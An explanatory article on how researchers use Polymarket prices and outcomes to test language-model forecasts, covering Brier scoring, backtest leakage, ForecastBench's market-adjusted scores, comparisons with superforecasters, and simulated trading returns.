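# Polymarket data in research on AI forecasting ability

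## What do researchers take from Polymarket, and how do they score forecasts?

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a future event happens, such as an election win or an interest-rate cut. A contract's price is therefore a rough public estimate of the event's probability. Researchers use Polymarket's records to test forecasts by large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Each forecast is a probability for a yes-or-no question. The researchers measure how close a model's probabilities come to the actual outcomes, and often whether the model was more accurate than the traders.

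### From question to payout

Each Polymarket market has a question and written rules for resolving it, which means officially settling it as Yes or No. The rules name the source used to decide the outcome, set an end date and cover ambiguous cases. Polymarket warns traders that the title only describes the question and that the rules determine how it resolves. A researcher who gives a model only the title may therefore be asking it a slightly different question from the one traders priced.

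Every yes-or-no market has a Yes contract and a No contract, and one dollar backs each pair. A new market has no price until two traders' offers add up to a dollar. For example, if one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the exchange uses their money to create one contract of each kind. From then on, people trade through an order book, which lists all open offers to buy and sell. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, so a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 give a displayed price of $0.37, even if nobody has traded at that price. If the gap between bid and ask is wider than $0.10, the site shows the last traded price instead.

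Researchers call the price of the Yes contract the market price and read it as the market's probability of the event. The contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a trader who thinks the chance is 50% values the contract at $0.50 and expects to gain by buying at $0.40. Such purchases push the price up. Traders can also sell before the outcome is known. Someone who bought at $0.40 can sell at $0.70 after news that makes the event seem more likely and gain $0.30, which gives people a reason to trade on news as soon as it arrives.

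Most markets settle through UMA, an outside system that supplies facts to programs on a blockchain. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Repeated objections lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token. Polymarket can restrict proposals in a given market to a list of addresses with an accurate record, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), although Polymarket writes that anyone can propose an outcome. Anyone may still object. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within a set window settle from an automatic price feed instead.

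The winning contract then pays $1 and the losing one pays nothing, but Polymarket also allows some yes-or-no markets to resolve to a split payout. A researcher who wants every outcome coded as 0 or 1 has to drop those markets or invent a rule for them.

### Five uses of the data

The same record can play quite different parts in a study, and what a result means depends on which part it played.

Some researchers take questions from Polymarket. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built FABench, a set of 287 questions, 33 of which came from Polymarket with their wording and resolution rules unchanged. Others mainly use Polymarket's outcomes to score forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) sampled 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, gave each model only the question, and compared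 its answer with the recorded outcome. They did not look at prices, so their scores don't show whether a model forecasts as well as the traders.

For that comparison, a study needs the market price as a competing forecast. FABench has 54 suitable questions, made up of the 33 from Polymarket and 21 of its own that match a Polymarket contract.

Researchers can also give the model the market price. ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, does this for many of its entrants. A model that sees the price and scores about as well as the price has shown very little ability of its own, though it may still be a useful forecaster. Wang and colleagues instead blocked known prediction-market sites from their models' searches.

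Finally, researchers use Polymarket prices or outcomes to choose which answers a model learns to imitate during training. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, trained a model this way.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues were early to combine most of these uses, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They drew questions and outcomes from five platforms, and 300 of the 914 test questions came from Polymarket. They compared their system with each platform's crowd forecast and trained a model on sample forecasts that had beaten the crowd. Across all the test questions, the system's average squared error was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd, had the lowest error, at 0.146.

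### Why the price must match the model's information

Researchers use Polymarket partly because it has so many questions. The questions also come with written rules that researchers would otherwise have to draft, because traders with money at stake have already argued over the wording. Traders still dispute resolutions, so Li and colleagues are too generous when they argue that financial settlement filters out ambiguous questions. The number of questions also somewhat overstates their variety. Polymarket runs crypto markets on five-minute windows, and one such series running around the clock would add 288 questions a day, all about the same cryptocurrency's price.

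Polymarket prices give researchers human forecasts with a time attached, which an ordinary question set lacks. Polymarket's *Get prices history* describes a public service that returns past prices with their timestamps, and in 2026 Polymarket added an option to request the price as of a chosen moment.

A fair comparison between a model and the market uses the matched-time price, which is the market price at the model's information cutoff. Suppose a model may use only what people knew on July 1, and the event resolves in mid-August. A price from August 10 reflects about six weeks of news that the model never saw, so the model will look bad against it. A price from early June puts the traders at a disadvantage, because they lacked news that the model could use. Wang and colleagues used prices from about one minute before the forecast date.

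### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the model forecasts questions whose outcomes are still unknown, so the outcomes cannot leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. However, results may take months, by which point newer models have replaced the ones in the test, and two models that entered in different months will have answered different questions.

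A backtest avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The researcher limits the model to information from before a past date and scores its forecasts the same day. This works only if no later information reaches the model. Such leakage happens in three main ways.

Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff as guidance for users, but the training data can include some later material. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose official cutoff was October 2023. When the prompt said its cutoff was November, the model gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in mid-November. Without that prompt, it had denied knowledge of the meeting. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

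Search can also reveal later information in less obvious ways. Web pages are edited but keep their old dates, and search engines rank old pages by what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous in the pandemic. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues combined an archive of pages captured before the forecast date with live search results that a second model screened for later information. The screening model was not given the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

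The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a dataset contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be Yes, because a No could not have been settled so early. A model that knows how the researchers built the set can therefore answer without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. Halawi and colleagues did avoid a related problem by spacing their simulated forecast dates between a question's opening and its scheduled close. Spacing them up to the actual resolution would have hinted at how the question resolved. FABench also discloses that its creators could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

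A live test closes all three routes, but a model can still copy the traders. If it has web access, it can look up the current price of the contract it is forecasting, and matching the market's score is then little evidence of forecasting ability.

### The scores

Nearly all of this work uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

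Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, however the questions resolve.

If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score on that question is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance in the outcome, and no forecaster can reduce it. The forecaster's own error adds (f − p)², which is zero only when f equals p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

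Squared probabilities are hard to read, which led Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, to propose the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores on this index are better. Always answering 50% scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.16 becomes 60. Because the square root is taken after averaging, the index ranks forecasters who answered the same questions just as the Brier score does. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would be a mistake, because the index would then measure absolute error, and a forecaster who believed an event had a 60% chance would score better, on average, by answering 100%.

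Always answering 50% is too easy a standard when most questions resolve the same way. The base-rate forecast is a stricter one. It gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolve Yes. If that share is q, the forecast's Brier score is q(1 − q). In the later half of Li and colleagues' Polymarket sample, which has 1,502 questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, this score was about 0.216, corresponding to outcomes split roughly 32 to 68. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 0.234 on those questions, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% but worse than the base-rate forecast. The base-rate forecast does benefit from a little hindsight, since nobody knows the exact share of Yes outcomes beforehand.

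### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, the model forecasts 60%, and the market price is $0.50. The model's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the market's is 0.25. On the Brier Index, the model leads by only 51 to 50, even though its forecast was exactly right and the traders were off by ten percentage points.

Luck can easily hide a model's advantage over the market. Consider an event with a 60% chance of happening, to which the model assigns 60% and the market 50%. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.09 smaller than the market's; if it does not, the model's error is 0.11 larger. The model's average advantage is 0.01, but the difference in errors has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098, nearly ten times that advantage.

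Over N independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average difference is 0.098/√N. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by luck alone about one time in twenty. Setting 0.01 equal to 1.96 × 0.098/√N gives N ≈ 370. FABench has 54 questions with a Polymarket price, so the standard error would be 0.013, larger than the 0.01 advantage the researcher is looking for.

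With 370 questions, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold, so a model with this advantage would fall short of it about half the time. A researcher needs about 750 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. Smaller advantages require far more questions. If the true chance is 55% and the market price implies 50%, it takes about 1,500 questions just for the expected gap to reach the threshold.

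All these figures assume that questions are independent, but Polymarket's often aren't, because one election can settle dozens of contracts at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit this by picking a winner in a 50/50 presidential race and answering every related question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time, the forecaster would do extremely well on hundreds of questions because of one lucky guess.

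## What do ForecastBench's scores on market questions measure?

ForecastBench's market score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market price on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench as a live test, reported in July 2026 that an AI system had outranked superforecasters on market questions. Superforecasters are people selected for an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Both the system and the superforecasters could see a market price before answering, so their scores partly reflect the traders' judgment.

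### The questions

The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described the current format in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Each set has 250 dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and counts of riots. Each set also has 250 market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER.

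The leaderboard pools the four platforms into one market score, so it does not show how well models forecast Polymarket's questions specifically. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) sampled from a bank of 2,060 market questions. Polymarket supplied 915 of them, and just over half of those were about sports. They aimed to take equal numbers from each platform, which would make Polymarket's share of the sample a quarter, but RAND had only 18 questions, so Polymarket's share was probably larger. The Metaculus questions do not come from a market, since Metaculus has no traders. ForecastBench treats the combined forecast of Metaculus users as the price.

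The institute builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due and records the market price at that time, called the freeze value. Many models receive this value in their prompts. The institute uses the price on the day forecasts are due, called the due-date price, only for scoring.

### The 2024 comparison with superforecasters

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters 20 randomly chosen questions each and nine days to answer them. About halfway through, the superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and take on more questions. The published human score uses the median forecast on each question, typically from about eight people.

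On 76 market questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.074. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-ranked model overall, scored 0.107 with freeze values in its prompt and 0.133 without them. GPT-4 Turbo, also with freeze values, did better on these questions, scoring 0.095. The due-date price scored 0.073, better than both models and about level with the superforecasters.

If a question had not resolved, Karger and colleagues scored a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's market price, reasoning that prices move toward the outcome as resolution approaches. Until the price moves, however, this method rewards agreement with the market. Take the earlier example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of $0.50. While the price stays there, a forecaster who correctly says 60% gets an interim score of 0.01, while one who copies the price gets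 a perfect 0. The better forecaster has the better expected score only once the question resolves.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Working from the benchmark's public code and data, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the median forecast scored 0.0830 on those outcomes and the due-date price scored 0.1003. The superforecasters, who had previously tied with the market, now had a clear lead. The two sets of questions are not identical, but one would expect a change in this direction when real outcomes replace later prices.

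### How the current score works

The superforecasters share no questions with the latest models, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds noted in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (2026). Raw Brier scores would therefore favor whoever happened to get easier questions. To correct for this, the institute treats a market question as hard if the market itself did badly on it. On the tournament leaderboard, which allows search, extra training and any other aid, the calculation is:

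Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the due-date price on the same questions

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

The constant C is the same for every forecaster. It equals the average squared error of the due-date price across all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Adding C to the adjusted score gives an estimate of the Brier score the forecaster would have had on the average question.

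For the superforecasters, the adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which corresponds to an index of 75.6. The adjustment raises the index from 71.2 because the market did worse on the superforecasters' questions than on the pool as a whole.

Because it uses a square root, the Brier Index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was, then withdrew the claim in March 2026. With hundreds of questions, though, a forecaster has almost nothing to gain by misstating a probability.

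The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it varies. The average forecaster does worse than the market price overall, and the shortfall is smallest when the price is near $0.50. It differs by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. This hardly affects the human result. Strong forecasters show a smaller difference of 0.013, and correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered changes their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The institute also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by ordinary Brier score.

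The index also changes over time even when the forecasts do not. In April 2026 the superforecasters' market index was 80.3 and the nearest AI system's was 75.8. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, converted these figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, because C had risen by 37% after the market did worse on the enlarged pool of questions. With August's value of C, the same two adjusted scores would make the AI's error only about 33% larger. The gap between the adjusted scores, about 0.020, does not depend on C, so it is safer to quote.

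### What a forecaster would score by copying

The score subtracts the market's own error, so anyone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero, which was an index of 72.3 in August 2026. Forecasters could not copy that price from their prompts, which held the older freeze value. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 questions and found Brier scores of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the freeze value. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to C gives a forecaster who submits every freeze value unchanged an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below it.

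Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market could be luck. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus randomly resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much the average adjusted score varied. With so many entries, a few would seem to beat the market by chance, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

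Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown (the freeze value), but the test compared them with the later price on the due date. A model that copied every freeze value would also lose to the due-date price and, given enough questions, could be counted among the 442. The number therefore does not show how many entries would have done better by copying.

Two entries beat the due-date price before the correction: a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI (adjusted score −0.0220, p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (adjusted score −0.0173, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard in 2024, before the outcomes were known, but much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled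 out in July 2026 because it ranked high on the same leaderboard.

The questions leave little room to beat the market, because about half have a price within $0.05 of $0 or $1. If the price is $0.97 and the true chance is 99%, a perfect forecaster's Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.0004 on average. The score of a forecaster who says 80% is worse than the market's by about 0.036. On such questions, the score mostly penalizes forecasters who depart from an accurate price.

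### How much freeze values help

The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price (the "freeze value") in the prompt and once without. These models have no other aids, so the difference shows how much the price affects their scores. Dominus found a median improvement of 15.7 index points across 30 such runs, 29 of which improved. The typical run did barely better than always answering 50% without the price, and still fell short of the copier line with it.

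Dominus gives these market scores for August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 72.3 |
| Freeze value, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Institute's own models, with freeze values | 68.1 |
| Institute's own models, without freeze values | 51.5 |

Some models clearly did rely on the price. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues concluded that it was simply copying the freeze values in its prompts. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those values, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and were within half a percentage point of them half the time.

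A forecast's resemblance to the market price is weaker evidence of how it was made when an outside team submitted the system. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the due-date price on 67% of its forecasts. Its developers have not published its prompts, so it is unclear whether it adjusted the freeze value, looked up the live price, or reached a similar figure from the news. Competent forecasters will also agree closely on questions whose answers are nearly certain, which make up half the market questions.

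A more direct test is whether combining a model's forecast with the market price predicts outcomes better than the price alone. Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, ran this test in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It first predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added each model's forecast and measured the improvement. Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the institute's own models added about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, which is practically nothing, while the superforecasters added about 0.09. Newer models did no better than older ones.

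That contrast probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Vaticinus Research gives the market price a Brier score of 0.131 on 56 of the superforecasters' questions, far worse than the 0.1003 that Dominus found for the due-date price on 57, probably because it used the freeze value. If so, the superforecasters had several days of news that the price did not reflect, and most of the models could not search for that news. But the superforecasters also beat the more recent due-date price, so the extra news cannot explain all of their advantage.

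### The claim of parity

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in overall accuracy, with market and dataset questions weighted equally. Cassi's system was the best, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions suit a model that can quickly look up past figures.

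Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry in the test, wrote in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that the superforecasters still ranked first overall in July, with an index of 69.3. The institute gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi on overall accuracy, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead as large as the one observed would arise by luck about 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal skill, but also with a modest advantage on either side.

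Cassi's lead on market questions is just as uncertain. Its adjusted score is better than the superforecasters' by 0.0047, while the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

Cassi uses market prices. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described in January 2026, several models produce a forecast from news searches. If the forecast differs greatly from the market price, another model reviews it and may change it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The institute said in July that the overall design had changed little. The superforecasters also had freeze values for all their market questions, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.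 The comparison is fairly even in that respect, but it does not show how well either would do without market prices.

Good Judgment replied within days in *Not So Fast* (2026). Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in July 2024. The age of those forecasts matters because the market price is the only link between the two groups. The comparison is unfair to AI if prices have become more accurate since 2024, because an AI system then needs more skill to get the same adjusted score, and unfair to the superforecasters if prices have become less accurate. The rise in C doesn't show which has happened, since it could reflect harder questions or worse prices.

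Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues let them discuss the questions during the second half of the exercise. The company says its own projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 test, and let them revise their forecasts as news arrives. It has a commercial interest in how well superforecasters score, but a larger team that kept updating could well have scored higher.

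Its complaint about the questions is sound. The institute's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a model can forecast in much the same way as a dataset question. A high market score is therefore not always evidence of judgment about unusual events.

Metaculus runs a separate live test that avoids the problem of old human forecasts by comparing new forecasts from its professional forecasters and from AI systems on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems, working as a team, trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 they trailed by only 0.26 points, a difference nowhere near significant. Good Judgment's claim, based on this test, that humans still led by a large margin is therefore out of date. The summer 2026 result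 supports the institute's finding of rough parity, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared by early December, so the human forecasts in ForecastBench's comparison are still those from July 2024.

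## Do language models forecast better than market prices?

The best language models with access to news now forecast about as accurately as the Polymarket price, but there is little evidence that any of them forecasts better. Without search, they do worse. In the clearest tests, the models can't see the price, whereas many ForecastBench entrants can. Some studies test only whether a model beats the base-rate forecast, which is easier than beating the traders. Others test whether a model could make money, which depends on costs and bet sizes as well as accuracy.

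### Beating the base rate

Li and colleagues tested six models without search. On their later Polymarket questions, which resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base-rate forecast (lower is better). On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the Claude models scored 56 or 57 and the base-rate forecast scored 53.5. Qwen2.5-32B had a Brier score of 0.210, too close to the base rate to count as better.

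The Claude models' training data may have included some outcomes. Li and colleagues treat the later questions as beyond all four models' training data, but by their own dates, three of the four have training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, after the period begins. This probably didn't help the models much, because Claude Opus 4.1, whose estimated cutoff of March 2025 falls before the period, had the best score. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.009 worse on the same questions, a statistically significant difference.

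These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also beat the base rate only slightly without search. Wang and colleagues posed 300 Polymarket questions as of March 2026 to three models released later. Only 22% of the questions resolved Yes, so the base-rate forecast scored 58.4 on the Brier Index. The models scored 59.1 to 61.3 without search and 61.4 to 62.0 with an archive of news from before the forecast date.

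A model can beat the base rate with general knowledge, such as the fact that long shots rarely win, but traders have that knowledge too and also follow the news.

### Beating the Polymarket price

The most direct comparison is FABENCH, a backtest in which Wang and colleagues gave eight models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, questions as of July 1, 2026. Without search, every model did worse than the market price at the same time on the 54 questions with a Polymarket contract, by 1.8 to 10.8 Brier Index points. With search, six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below the price and 2.7 points above it, and the best three beat it.

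Search probably narrows the gap because much of what traders know is public. One FABENCH question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave probabilities of 60% to 83%. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and rising inflation, and every model lowered its probability to 30% or less. The bank then raised the rate.

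Across all 287 FABENCH questions, the models that read more pages gained more from search. Kimi K3 read nearly seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best model without search, read less than one and gained 2.4. Leaked news probably explains little of these gains, since an archive of pages captured before July 1 alone produced about four-fifths of the average gain.

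Search does not help when the published evidence is misleading. Disney's live-action *Moana* earned $43.1 million in its opening weekend, but the models, in line with industry forecasts, had given probabilities of 72% to 99% that it would earn more than $56.6 million.

The models and the market price are best treated as roughly tied. A lead of 2.7 index points is about 0.02 on the Brier score. Luck could easily produce a gap of that size with 54 questions, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. The models also answered the same questions using the same search tools, so six scores near the price are much weaker evidence than six separate tests would be.

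The market prices may also have been a weak benchmark. Half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had no more than about $10,400 in total trading, and one had only $732. Of the other 21 contracts, 19 differed from the corresponding FABENCH question in settlement source or postponement rule, so traders were pricing a slightly different event.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, also planned to compare models with the Polymarket price at the time of each forecast, but they reported no score for the price. Their results therefore show only whether search helps. They tested nine small, freely downloadable models on 216 markets, with and without access to Reddit posts from before the forecast date. Access improved the Brier score of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the best score with Reddit, 0.179, compared with 0.234 without it.

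The choice of markets exaggerates this benefit. Ye and colleagues had a model check whether the Reddit archive supported the actual outcome, and kept only markets with strong support. That removed many of the cases in which reading Reddit would have misled a forecaster. The posts still made forecasts worse on some topics. On questions about whether a song would top the Billboard chart, models took fans' excitement as evidence and moved away from No, which was usually the right answer.

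Ye and colleagues also chose nearly equal numbers of Yes and No outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets they started with had resolved No. This balancing would make even accurate prices look inaccurate. Suppose traders correctly price 100 contracts at $0.17, and 17 resolve Yes. If a researcher keeps those 17 and only 17 of the 83 that resolved No, half the events in the set happened, even though every contract was priced at $0.17. Anyone who uses these markets to compare models with traders would have to correct for this.

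### Prices on other platforms

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news and forecast separately. Another copy looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches again to settle them. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because the models tend to be too cautious. It turns 60% into about 67%, and 80% into about 92%.

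Averaging alone improved the score on 498 ForecastBench questions, from 0.118 for a single forecast to 0.114 for the mean of ten. FABENCH used one forecast per question, so its scores may understate how well the same models could forecast.

These are the company's own results against market prices:

| Test | System's Brier score | Price's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions, price shown to the system | 0.075 | 0.096 |
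| The same questions, price hidden | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| 1,610 forecasts on liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| 64 markets in a live test, price hidden | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The ForecastBench questions are the multi-platform set from July 2024, and the liquid markets come from a single platform that Alur and colleagues do not name. They chose 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, and had the system forecast each one as of five dates.

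The system could beat one set of prices and trail the other because the prices differed in quality. Every market in the liquid set had at least 5,000 contracts traded, whereas some of the ForecastBench "prices" are Metaculus forecasts, made without betting money.

The ForecastBench prices were probably also out of date. Alur and colleagues give the market price a score of 0.096, but Karger and colleagues had found 0.073 for the due-date price on the 76 market questions from the same round. Both teams give the superforecasters 0.074, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, Alur and colleagues used the older freeze value, while their system could search for news from the following ten days. The system's score of 0.075 would roughly tie with the due-date price.

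The language model's loss to market prices on liquid markets may also be due to chance. Alur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.057 for the difference, and their test appears to treat the five forecasts for each market as independent, which would make that p-value too low.

A live test in August 2025 used the same kind of market. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored slightly better than the market price, but the sample is too small to show which forecasts better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

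*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest sign that models can beat a market price. It compares more than 94,000 forecasts by 18 models with the prices at the same time, using events from Polymarket and Kalshi, another real-money exchange. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored better than the price, by 0.003 to 0.008, while two versions of GPT-5.5 scored worse.

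The 95% intervals for the three leads exclude zero, though only barely for GPT-5.6 Sol, and with 18 models, a few may appear to lead by chance. The models could also have gained leads this small by slightly adjusting a market price, if they had seen one. The pooled results do not show whether the models beat Polymarket in particular. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the best bots nearly matched professional forecasters. The contest compared bots with people's forecasts, so it does not show whether bots can beat a market price.

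### Combining a model with the price

A model that forecasts less accurately than the market can still improve on the market price when the two forecasts are averaged. On the liquid markets, Alur and colleagues found that the weighted average that best predicted the outcomes put about two-thirds of the weight on the price and one-third on the model. This average scored 0.106, better than the price (0.111) or the model (0.126) alone. The gain was larger than the one Halawi and colleagues had found in 2024.

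The reason is that the model and the traders make partly different mistakes. If the model has weight w, the Brier score of the average is

w × (model's score) + (1 − w) × (price's score) − w(1 − w) × D

D is the mean squared difference between the model's forecast and the price. With one-third of the weight on the model, the first two terms come to about 0.116, so a final score of 0.106 implies that D was about 0.044, or a typical difference of 21 percentage points. D was similar in the live test, at 0.052 across 1,750 forecasts on open markets.

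A model that copies the price has a D of zero and adds nothing to the average. A model that added random errors to the price would disagree with it, but its score would worsen by as much as D, so averaging would not help. Giving a model some weight in the average helps only if its score trails the price's by less than D. The Bridgewater system trailed by 0.015, well under its D of 0.044, so it must have had some useful information or judgment that the price did not reflect.

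Most of the ForecastBench models that added almost nothing to the price could not search for news. The Bridgewater system could, which probably explains much of the contrast. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, where the system had already seen the price, averaging its forecast with the price again did not help, and the score went from 0.075 to 0.079.

### Making money

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) tested whether models could trade profitably on Polymarket. Between February 6 and 12, 2026, they recorded order books and related news, showed both to seven models, and let each model choose which contracts to buy. They then simulated the purchases at the recorded prices, scaling a $10 base stake by the model's stated confidence.

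| Model | Share of trades that won | Return on money invested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Only two models made money, which may be no worse than the human record. Wang and colleagues cite research by Akey and colleagues that found about 69% of Polymarket users lose money.

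Winning more often did not always mean earning more, because the return also depends on what the model paid. A contract bought at $0.90 has to win more than 90% of the time to be profitable, compared with more than 10% for one bought at $0.10.

The two profits could easily be luck. MiMo's average return per trade was about 0.02 standard deviations, and Gemini's was about 0.01. With roughly 5,200 trades at most, the average would have to reach about 0.027 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A few winning long shots returned more than 1,000% each and had a large effect on the totals.

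The profits also shrank as the stakes grew, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the rest of it is filled at higher prices. Gemini's return fell as the base stake rose toward $1,000, while MiMo's held up fairly well until about $500. The profit calculation leaves out trading fees.

Trading costs can make an accurate forecast unprofitable to trade on. In the earlier order book, the bid is $0.34 and the ask is $0.40. If the true chance is 39% and a model forecasts 39%, the model is more accurate than the displayed price of $0.37. But buying either contract would lose money on average, because a Yes contract costs $0.40 and is worth $0.39, while a No contract costs $0.66 and is worth $0.61.

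Even without trading costs, a model with a better Brier score than the market can lose money if it bets the same amount on every question. Suppose the price is $0.50 on four questions. On one, the model's forecast and the true chance are both 70%. On the other three, the model's forecast is 55% and the true chance is 40%. The model's expected Brier score is slightly better than the market's because its forecast is right where it differs most from the price. But if it buys one Yes contract on each question, the expected result is a gain of $0.20 on the first and a loss of $0.10 on each of the others, for a net loss of $0.10.

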